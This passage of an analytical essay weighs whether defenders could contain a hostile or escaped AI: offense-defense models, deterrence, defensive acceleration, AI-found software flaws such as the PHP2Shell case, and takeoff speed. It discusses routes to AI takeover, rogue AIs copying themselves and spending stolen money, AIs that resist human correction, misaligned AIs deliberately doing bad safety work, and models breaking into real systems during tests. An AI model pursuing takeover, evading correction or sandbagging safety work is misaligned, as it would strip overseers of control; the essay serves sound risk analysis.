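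Herd's conclusion depends on the first attacker winning, but he gives little support for that. He says a hidden AI could improve itself exponentially, but everyone else's AI would be improving too. A hidden project that starts with 1% as many resources as everyone else combined, and grows at the same rate, will still have 1% as many ten years later. If it doubles its resources every three months while the others take six, it needs about 40 months to catch up, and it must hide its factories and power supply that whole time.

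A hidden project could win without catching up if attack were much easier than defense. Herd believes it is, because setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than stopping one. That is true of explosions, but he needs to show that it is also true of attempts to take over the world.

### The attacker's choice of weapon

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre writes that the world needs a pivotal act if conflict between powerful AIs comes to depend on a technology that favors either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that can be developed and used cheaply or quietly.

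To explain what it means to favor intelligence, Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with fleets of drones. One AI is 1.5 times as smart as the other, and Tyre asks how many extra drones the weaker one needs to compensate. If a few are enough, a large alliance of weaker AIs can beat a smarter one, but if no realistic number is enough, the size of the alliance hardly matters.

Cost matters because governments can control weapons that are expensive and hard to hide. Nuclear weapons strongly favor the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and are difficult to develop, so only about nine countries have them. Governments would have little hope of controlling them if anyone could make one at home.

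If no technology meets both requirements, Tyre thinks that many fairly well-aligned AIs could defeat attacks by even the world's most powerful system, as long as that system is not far ahead of the second best and the AIs do not conspire with one another. The AIs could jointly punish anyone who broke a rule against destructive acts. Each would have a reason to support the rule, because an attempt to overthrow it would fail.

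Tyre nevertheless expects such a technology to turn up, because attackers choose the method of attack. Defenders who can stop hacking, disease and drones are still vulnerable if the attacker finds a fourth method. Each new generation of AI may also discover new weapons, so a world that is safe now may not be safe a few months later. If each generation independently had a 10% chance of producing a weapon that met Tyre's requirements, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of ten generations produced one.

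The attacker's choice of route also limits how much people can rely on having several defenses. Layers of defense work well when an attack has to get through all of them. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand succeeds. But if there are five separate ways to take over the world, an attacker may need only one of them to be open. If defenders have an independent 90% chance of closing each one, their chance of closing all five is only 59%.

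It does so only if that route leads all the way to a takeover. One of Tyre's readers made a similar objection. Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine, yet it failed to conquer the country. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost the war. Tyre replied that aggressors usually want to take something and seldom want to annihilate their opponent, which Russia could do to Ukraine with nuclear weapons. People may also mostly remember wars that were fairly even, because very uneven ones end quickly or never start. The objection left Tyre uncertain.

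Because an attacker can choose its weapon, defenders are only as safe as their weakest point, but this doesn't show how weak that point is. Suppose there are twenty independent lines of attack. If each has a 1% chance of being able to defeat the defenders, the chance that at least one can is 18%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 88%. Tyre calls the pessimistic assumptions very reasonable, but the attacker's freedom to choose doesn't make 10% more plausible than 1%. To justify strong pessimism, someone would have to show that a decisive weapon is likely to exist and that defenders are unlikely to be able to counter it.

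### Defenders who may not act

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) adds reasons for pessimism that have less to do with weapons. People may not trust good AIs enough to let them act, and those AIs may lack the resources they need. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

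Byrnes thinks that leaves a few extreme options. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building this kind of AI, hand the defense to friendly AIs that don't let people correct them, or build an enormous defense system after an AI has caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively.

Having to obey the law also makes defense harder. A rogue AI can copy itself onto other people's computers and spend stolen money, while an aligned AI normally has to get its owner's approval and respect everyone else's rights. In return, the aligned AI can work openly with banks, courts and the police, but these institutions take time to decide.

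According to Herd, Byrnes is mainly concerned with all-out attacks by misaligned AI soon after it appears, before society has strengthened its defenses. Herd thinks such attacks are less likely because he expects developers will get AI to follow instructions. The two writers therefore fear different attackers, and a defense that worked against an escaped AI might not work against a government.

Trust and law are real obstacles, but they depend on decisions that people can change. A legislature could decide in advance what a defensive AI may do in an emergency, and officials could practice using it. A takeoff of several years would leave time for these preparations, though politicians might well not use it. If takeoff took three weeks, defenders would have only the permissions they already had.

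### When more effort favors the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that the balance can change with the amount both sides invest, even if the technology and the ratio between their efforts stay the same. This means it isn't a fixed property of a weapon, though people often describe it as one.

In their clearest example, a defender's software contains *N* flaws that nobody knows about. An attacker and a defender both search for them. If the defender finds a flaw, the attacker can't use it, so the attacker gains only from flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If the attacker finds *A* flaws at random and the defender finds *D*, the expected number that the attacker can use is

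A × (N − D) / N.

The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed a given flaw. Neither side can find more than *N* flaws. The table applies the formula to software with ten flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds twice as many, up to ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
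| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. Past the midpoint, the defender has found so many flaws that few are left to exploit. In the last column, which addresses Tyre's fear of a smarter opponent, the attacker searches twice as well. It does better at every stage except the last, where no flaws are left to exploit.

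For this to happen, the defender must be able to find every flaw that the attacker can. If only the attacker can notice one of the ten, that flaw stays open however much the defender spends. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but developers constantly write new software. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to favor defense decisively only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear. It would help if both sides used similar tools, because they would then tend to find the same flaws.

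Timing can matter even more than skill. If an attacker gets new tools first and finds eight flaws while the defender has found only two, the attacker can use 6.4 of them on average, far more than at any point where both sides have found the same number. Defenders may therefore lose partway through the search even if they would be safe once it was finished.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. When armies are small, an attacker can mass its troops at a thin point in the line. When they are large enough, the defender can hold the whole border in strength. The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold:

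- Where the defender has full coverage, the attack fails.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- With less investment, the attacker is likely to find gaps.
- The attack achieves something substantial if it gets through anywhere, and almost nothing if it fails everywhere.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors miss and get in one another's way. Suppose each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, and half of the missiles that get through hit their targets. Ten missiles against ten interceptors then produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker here. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defense against drone swarms could go either way.

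So their work makes the pessimistic claim more specific, but it doesn't show that defense will win. The claim requires a form of attack that defenders can never fully cover, or one that succeeds before they can. The attack must also be enough to take over the world, not just to sink one warship.

### Adaptation and its limits

Another reply is that the balance between offense and defense has seldom shifted as far as people feared. Computing power has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, and hackers still haven't brought down the internet. Maxwell Tabarrok's *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* explains why large shifts might be rare. People who predict disaster extend the trend in weapons but forget that defenders will adapt.

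His example is the assassination of American presidents. Accurate long-range rifles let assassins shoot from a distance, so the government bought armored cars and put presidents behind bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any effective protection that cost less than the carrier. The price of the carrier is therefore an upper limit on what the drones can cost the navy, and the more a new weapon threatens to destroy, the more its targets can afford to spend on stopping it.

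Tabarrok's argument works well for presidents and aircraft carriers, because a country that loses one survives to protect the next. An attack that disempowers everyone would leave nobody able to adapt. Tabarrok also assumes that an affordable countermeasure exists and that defenders have time to build it. Long-term stability is little comfort if an attacker can win permanently during one short period. Many peoples in history lost their land to better-armed invaders and never got it back, regardless of how the balance later changed.

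How well defenders can adapt therefore depends on takeoff speed. If a new weapon appears every two years and a countermeasure takes one year, the world is exposed about half the time. If weapons appear every two months and countermeasures still take a year, the world is almost always exposed. AI can shorten the time it takes to design a countermeasure, but factories still have to make it and people have to install it.

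Partial progress could even make things worse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and the Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They find that states do best when defense has a large advantage, since a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. A large advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars tend to be short and small. States do worst in between, where they spend heavily on deterring attacks and the wars are large. This result is about wars between states, though, and even a short war would be disastrous for people if the winner were an AI that had no use for them.

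### Deterrence and coalitions

A defense doesn't have to stop every attack if potential attackers expect to lose by trying. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat this as a choice between gambles. An AI, or the person who controls it, attacks if

pV + (1 − p)F > W,

where *p* is the chance of victory, *V* the value of winning, *F* the value of failing and *W* the value of not attacking.

On a scale invented for this example, winning is worth 1 to the attacker, peace is worth 0.5, and a failed attack is worth *F*. If failure is no worse than peace, any chance of victory makes attacking worthwhile. If failure is slightly worse than peace, so that *F* is 0.4, the attacker needs a chance above about 17%. If the others punish failure severely and *F* is −1, the attacker needs a chance above 75%. The punishment could be retaliation or, if the attacker needs something the others produce, the loss of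 trade.

Herd's prisoner's dilemma disappears if attacking is a bad gamble. But it can return if owners fear an attack, because an owner who expects others to attack places less value on waiting. If that value, *W*, falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance of victory needed to justify attacking drops from 75% to 60%. Good defenses help because they lower the attacker's chance of victory and make waiting safer for everyone else.

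Deterrence requires knowing whom to punish, and the culprit must have something to lose. A government has cities and an economy, but an escaped AI with copies in unknown places may have neither, and a threat won't deter someone who wants to destroy the world. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether very advanced AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive power to more people. Deterrence has a long record among nuclear states, so it is much more likely to work if the main danger is a change in the balance between governments than if destructive power spreads widely.

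*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes keeping the number of dangerous actors small enough for deterrence to work. Because few companies can make advanced chips, states and a new international body could track the world's computing power. The body could cut off access to the computers and models it controlled, and states could respond to dangerous projects with measures ranging from shared off-switches to, in extreme cases, intervention by a single country. Giving both the body and the states the power to act is supposed to stop either from becoming a tyrant.

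Such a coalition addresses Herd's problem of a growing number of owners, but it makes defense depend on coordination. The two conditions can then fail together, because if the leading governments fall out, they lose both their agreement and the monitoring that protected them from everyone else.

### Defenses that don't depend on good AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to shift the offense-defense balance toward defense. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes defensive acceleration as speeding up technologies that are better for protecting than for destroying, in ways that don't give more power to a central authority. The approach is meant to keep people safe without assuming that good people or good AIs are in charge.

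Buterin illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Air filtering is widespread, and a day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. About 60% of people wear masks when a tester sounds and stay home if infected. In an earlier decade the outbreak might have been five times worse than Covid, but it dies out within two months.

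None of these defenses has to be perfect, because an epidemic shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If a virus would normally spread from each patient to 2.5 others, filters that halve transmission and precautions that cut the rest by 40% reduce the figure to 0.75. Filters and masks also avoid two of the problems with deterrence and Byrnes's good AIs, since nobody has to identify the attacker or trust an AI to fight back. They protect people from natural diseases too, which gives governments a reason to pay for them even if they doubt that AI is dangerous. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a program for defensive technology after reading Buterin's earlier essay on the subject.

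The objection Buterin found most compelling was that defensive acceleration would be fine with fifty years to prepare, but human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. He responded with rules that could take effect sooner. Users of AI would have to pay for the harm they caused with it, and the law could hold people liable if an AI hijacked their poorly protected equipment. This would give the owners of computers and laboratories a reason to secure them.

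If that were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. For example, large AI chips could require weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, and all the chips would stop if any body refused. He admits that safety rules usually exempt a country's own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe. So even the leading advocate of decentralized defense would resort to a form of central control if takeoff were fast, and that control would have to cover armed forces, the actors least willing to accept it.

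### Using AI to defend against AI

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) proposes using AI to prepare for stronger AI. It describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, people use AI they can safely control to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable AI. The safety loop has to keep up with the capabilities loop or help people slow it down.

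Carlsmith thinks alignment research is the most important use of this labor, but much of the labor could go into protecting the world from AIs that escape control. AIs could prove mathematically that important software is free of certain kinds of flaws, watch for rogue AIs, detect attempts to manipulate people, and help develop vaccines and tests. Ordinary AIs doing business would also leave rogue AIs fewer easy ways to gain money and influence, although Carlsmith doubts that this is the best place to put effort.

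Many people and AIs could each make a modest improvement, so none of these actions has to save the world on its own. Carlsmith calls this approach "a pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Unlike Yudkowsky's pivotal act, it doesn't require an AI strong enough to overpower every competitor, since thousands of narrower AIs could repair software or test vaccines.

Carlsmith's most useful idea for judging the defense condition is a "sweet spot", a period when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The AIs that strengthen the world's defenses during this period don't have to be fully aligned, as long as they do useful work when people check it and can't take over. The table of ten systems therefore overstates the danger during this period, because some misaligned systems can be working for the defense.

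However, misaligned AIs might deliberately do bad safety work while doing good work on other things. People might also fail to recognize good safety work, and any AI strong enough to help might also be strong enough to take over. Carlsmith considers all three objections serious. He also worries that AI will learn to speed up capabilities research well before it can do much for safety, and that companies won't devote enough AI labor to safety. One careful company can't solve this alone because, as Carlsmith points out, another may be less cautious.

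The sweet spot may also be very short. If it covers a fifth of the time between human-level and vastly superhuman AI, it would last about seven months in a three-year takeoff and four days in a three-week one. Developers could lengthen it by agreeing to pause there, or by taking precautions that keep stronger AIs from becoming dangerous. If they did neither, defenders in a three-week takeoff would have to rely almost entirely on what they had built beforehand.

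## Has AI so far helped attackers or defenders more?

AI has strengthened both attackers and defenders but has not yet given either side a decisive win. In cybersecurity, which has the most evidence, defenders have so far avoided a disaster, partly because they had the strongest models first. In biology, a laboratory trial found that AI helped novices little, but it tested models that are now more than a year old. In persuasion, AI is more persuasive than skilled people when it argues openly, but months of covert argument had almost no effect.

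The defense condition, that many aligned AIs can contain a few dangerous ones, is less likely to hold if attackers already gain much more from AI than defenders do.

### A head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave access to its launch partners and to more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws in such software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

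Anthropic worried that securing the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to improve substantially within months. A draft announcement had leaked about two weeks before the launch. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the draft warned of coming models that would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious software flaws by May 22. Checking flaws, reporting them to the software's makers and getting them fixed had replaced finding them as the slow part of the work, so Anthropic began to shift its support toward repairs. *Expanding Project Glasswing* states Anthropic's hope for "a permanent advantage for defenders".

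Anthropic sells these models, so an outside review is useful. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting a known one. It combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure the second skill, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

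Only one of those tests was explicitly about defense, so the index mainly measures the skills an attacker needs. But skill at exploiting flaws also helps defenders, because a model that can demonstrate an attack can confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, which saves human experts a lot of checking.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the program had also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

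The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited open-source software, had reportedly used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This fits the theory from the previous section that defenders gain once they have searched so thoroughly that few flaws remain, but it could also mean that all these scanners miss the same flaws. Most software has also had far less scrutiny than curl.

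The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model separately and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The clearest improvement was on simulated attacks with many steps. The model completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed each time. But the journalist Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A large gain against weak targets would help criminals, but we can infer less from it about an attack on a government or a rival AI developer.

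### What happened with PHP

AI helped find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026, defenders had to fix the flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, while attackers were already trying to exploit them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | A security firm and OpenAI separately report the same underlying problem |
| October 17 | Amazon sees the first attempts to exploit it |
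| October 20 | The flaws' identification numbers begin to circulate online |
| October 21 | PHP's developers release the fixes |
| October 22 | Attack attempts have reached the millions |
| October 28 | News appears of a breach at a network linked to the US government |
| November 19 | News appears of seven more critical fixes, one of them for a gap in the October repair |

According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024, but nobody could show how an attack would work. Each possible fix risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on one, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay a structural failure.

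AI changed the situation by showing that the danger was real. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the security firm Calif was auditing PHP through an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. After Calif and OpenAI reported their findings, the repair became the foundation's top priority. It still took 71 days. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), the repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

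The people involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready, because current models can quickly turn a known flaw into a working attack. They nearly succeeded, but according to Pearlman, the flaws' identification numbers spread on forums with an exaggerated severity score, and then Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack working. On the morning of the release, another company published software that already contained the fix.

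*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attacks to three days before the leak, so the leak doesn't explain them. Either someone had stolen the details or other people had found the flaws themselves. The second is plausible, since Calif and OpenAI had reached the same problem independently. A defender therefore can't assume a discovery is secret just because nobody has leaked it.

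Reports of the damage can seem contradictory because some count attempts and others count successful break-ins. The headline of *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) puts attempts in the millions. But *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes limited success, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no successful mass attack. The most serious case so far involved hackers linked to China. They compromised 24 firewalls and breached a government-linked network, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026).

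Defenders did fairly well, but they also had some luck. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits much of this to the secrecy, which let the biggest web hosts install fixes before the public release. The flaws were also hard to exploit, and the next ones might not be. Many servers still lacked the fix at the end of October, and some intruders may have gone unnoticed.

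The defense also caused disruption and extra work. Many websites went offline as a precaution, and Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws but also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. One of the seven later fixes that Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* was for something the October release had missed.

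Hurried repairs can also break the systems they protect. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the Associated Press (2026) reported on a string of failures in mid-November at companies and government agencies, and found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. But the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. An attacker can therefore do some harm without breaking in, if fear of an attack forces defenders to make risky changes quickly.

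### How long does a head start last?

Giving defenders a model first helps only until attackers have one that is about as good. Defenders are safe from a flaw if

finding time + repair time + installation time < lag + attack time.

Defenders' time to fix a flaw starts when they get the model. It equals the lag before attackers get an equally capable model, plus the attack time, which is how long attackers then need to find and exploit the flaw. If AI makes the attack time very short, defenders have little more than the lag.

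The Chinese company Moonshot gave some indication of the lag when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

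| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot had given the new model much more training in general, and a model that gets better at writing and understanding software also gets better at breaking it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scores 65.7% on a difficult coding test, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A developer would probably have to give up much of that coding ability to make the model harmless.

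Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4, about seven months after Project Glasswing began. That is only a rough guide to the lag, because Moonshot's test differs from those in Epoch AI's index, and the company says its model is still behind the best closed ones. Mythos Preview was also seven months ahead of the trend, so if the trend continued, other leading models would have reached its level around November anyway, though the confidence interval runs from July 2026 to May 2027.

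A repair like PHP's takes 71 days, about a third of a seven-month head start. Defenders would have to find such a flaw in the first 140 days to have a fix ready before the head start ended, and people would still have to install it. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can withdraw it, and people who download it can train it further for attacks. Open models also help some defenders, especially small projects that never received access to Mythos Preview.

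If a fast takeoff made AI progress ten times faster, the same seven-month head start would shrink to three weeks. AI could speed up repairs too, but at PHP a person still makes every decision about a report and works on every patch. Even if AI cut PHP's 71 days to 30, the fix would come too late. Defenders might therefore do well in a takeoff of several years but fail in one of a few weeks, even with equally good models.

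### Biology

The main fear in biology is that AI could give untrained people the practical skills to make a dangerous pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that tested part of this fear in a real laboratory. The trial ran from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and measured how many completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

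In the group with AI, 5.2% finished the whole set, compared with 6.6% of the other group. These were about four and five people, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on this measure. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even this difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

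This is good evidence that in mid-2025 AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might benefit more from advice, and it doesn't cover the models of late 2026.

Developers' own assessments of newer models are more worrying. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached its lower danger threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new kinds. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. These thresholds help a company choose safeguards, but they don't measure how many more people could succeed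 in a laboratory, so they can't replace a new trial.

The trial and the thresholds are both about attackers. To compare attackers with defenders, we would also need to know how much AI speeds up detecting outbreaks and designing and manufacturing vaccines. Defenders also have to test vaccines on people and deliver them, and better models can shorten those steps only so far.

### Persuasion

Fraudsters and public health campaigns can both use persuasion, so it isn't clearly a tool for attack or defense. It matters here because a person or an AI trying to take power could use it to win support or to stop others from resisting.

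In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is especially informative because people had to give up money, not just change an answer on a survey.

A hidden AI campaign may be much less persuasive than an open one. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

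The two experiments are compatible, since both found that AI can be very persuasive when it argues openly. The weak covert result is reassuring because open persuasion is easier to notice, which gives opponents a chance to answer. It is less reassuring for a close election, where a shift of 1 point across all voters could change the winner. The covert chatbot was also limited to conversations where its topic came up, and a company that controlled people's news as well as their chatbot would have many more opportunities to influence them.

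Neither result shows what happens when people have their own AI advisers. An adviser might expose a misleading argument as soon as the user hears it, or it might itself try to persuade the user on someone else's behalf.

### From people with AI to AI against AI

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people using AI against human institutions. Even the more autonomous attacks usually have people behind them. foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes states using AI for partly autonomous cyberattacks, whereas the 2025 edition treated the danger as mostly hypothetical. The Claude models that entered real systems in 2026 are closer to an AI acting on its own, but they were trying to complete tests, not take power.

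Defenders could do better in a conflict among many superhuman systems. Much of the delay at PHP came from a small team that couldn't agree and from server owners who were slow to install updates. AI defenders could write, test and install a fix in hours if people allowed them to. The 2026 record may therefore underestimate how well AI can help defenders, because it reflects good tools used by slow organizations.

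Future attacks could also be worse than the record so far suggests. Attackers and defenders in 2026 had models that were months apart at most, while a leader in a fast takeoff might be much further ahead. Most of today's criminals want money and need the internet to keep working, so they have no reason to cause as much damage as they can. An AI or a government seeking permanent control might wait, prepare several attacks and use them together. Surviving years of ordinary break-ins would be weak evidence that defenders could survive the first attack of that kind.

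The results from different fields also can't be averaged. If AI made software nearly impossible to hack but made a pandemic much easier to start, an attacker could choose to start a pandemic instead of hacking.

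## Which kind of takeoff does the evidence point to?

The evidence favors a takeoff of several months to a few years over one of decades, because AI already speeds up AI research considerably. Little evidence supports a takeoff of days or weeks. Polarity is harder to judge, since several companies have similar capabilities now, but the gaps between them could widen once AI does most of the research.

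### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the chimpanzee

In 2018 Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that does something very well, someone will build one that does it a little worse and matters almost as much. An AI that could do half of a laboratory's research would be very valuable, so companies would build and sell it long before they had one that could do all of it. Weaker AI would therefore have already changed the world by the time stronger AI arrived.

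Yudkowsky answered with the example of human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, but people have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees haven't built rockets of any kind. If intelligence has thresholds like this one, a small improvement that takes an AI past a threshold could turn it from one that looks unimpressive into one that outdoes everyone.

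Christiano replied that natural selection hardly rewarded chimpanzees for being good at technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at it could go unused for millions of years. AI developers constantly search for useful abilities, so they should find such changes early, while the gains are still small. This reply is good for abilities that developers know how to measure but weaker for one that nobody tests, especially if that ability makes many existing skills useful in combination.

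So far, weaker versions have come first, and they have mattered. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. The jumps in ability have also been small by Yudkowsky's standard. Even Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend in exploiting software flaws is far smaller than the gap between a chimpanzee and a person.

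Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on one explicit forecast about the pace of AI progress. In a 2021 debate, Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both had thought this unlikely, and the result favors Yudkowsky by only about two to one.

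Christiano's forecast about the economy also looks somewhat doubtful. World growth is still far below the 19% a year that his definition of a slow takeoff requires. In a November interview that Patel introduces in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If it did, weaker versions would have come first, as he predicted, but they would have had little time to transform the economy. Yudkowsky's main claim, about what happens to systems well beyond human level, has not been tested.

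### When does AI research accelerate itself?

Suppose AI does all the research that improves AI software, on a fixed number of chips. As with the software explosion described earlier, progress accelerates only if doubling research input more than doubles software efficiency. This means *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles each time research input doubles, must be greater than 1.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, gives a formula for how fast this happens. Each doubling takes

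2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where *p* reflects how much researchers get in one another's way when more of them work at once. The table below sets *p* at an illustrative 0.5. The first doubling takes 11 days, about what their median assumptions imply, and *r* stays constant.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 68% longer | about 8 years |
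| 1 | the same | 110 days |
| 1.2 | 6% shorter | 86 days |
| 3.6 | 22% shorter | 46 days |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency had recently been doubling every three months. At that pace, ten doublings would take two and a half years. The table covers their full range of values for *r* and shows how much the forecast depends on this uncertain number. At the low end the explosion mostly dies out, but raising *r* from 1 to 1.2 changes the timing by only a few weeks.

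Their model also depends on how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labor, but they expect progress to speed up only 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, because experiments still need chips. The model also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, which they put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

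With these ranges, they estimate about a 60% chance that AI will make more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. For the same amounts of progress within four months, they estimate 40% and 10%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, but this progress would start from AI that already matched top experts at AI research.

The 60% estimate depends less on runaway acceleration than it might seem. Software has supplied about half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. A steady eightfold speed-up for one year would be enough to achieve that. Ten years of overall progress in one year would require an average twentyfold speed-up, so Forethought expects this only if *r* stays high and the limit is far away.

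Davidson and Houlden say they have little faith in the specific numbers, and the distance to the limit is largely a guess. The model keeps the number of chips fixed, which makes progress too slow, and assumes that developers never pause to check whether their AI is safe, which makes progress too fast. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of improvement, while Davidson and Houlden expect at least several.

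### How much faster is research already?

Until recently, nobody outside the companies could check whether AI was speeding up their research. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes their findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and growth in training compute did not explain the difference. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

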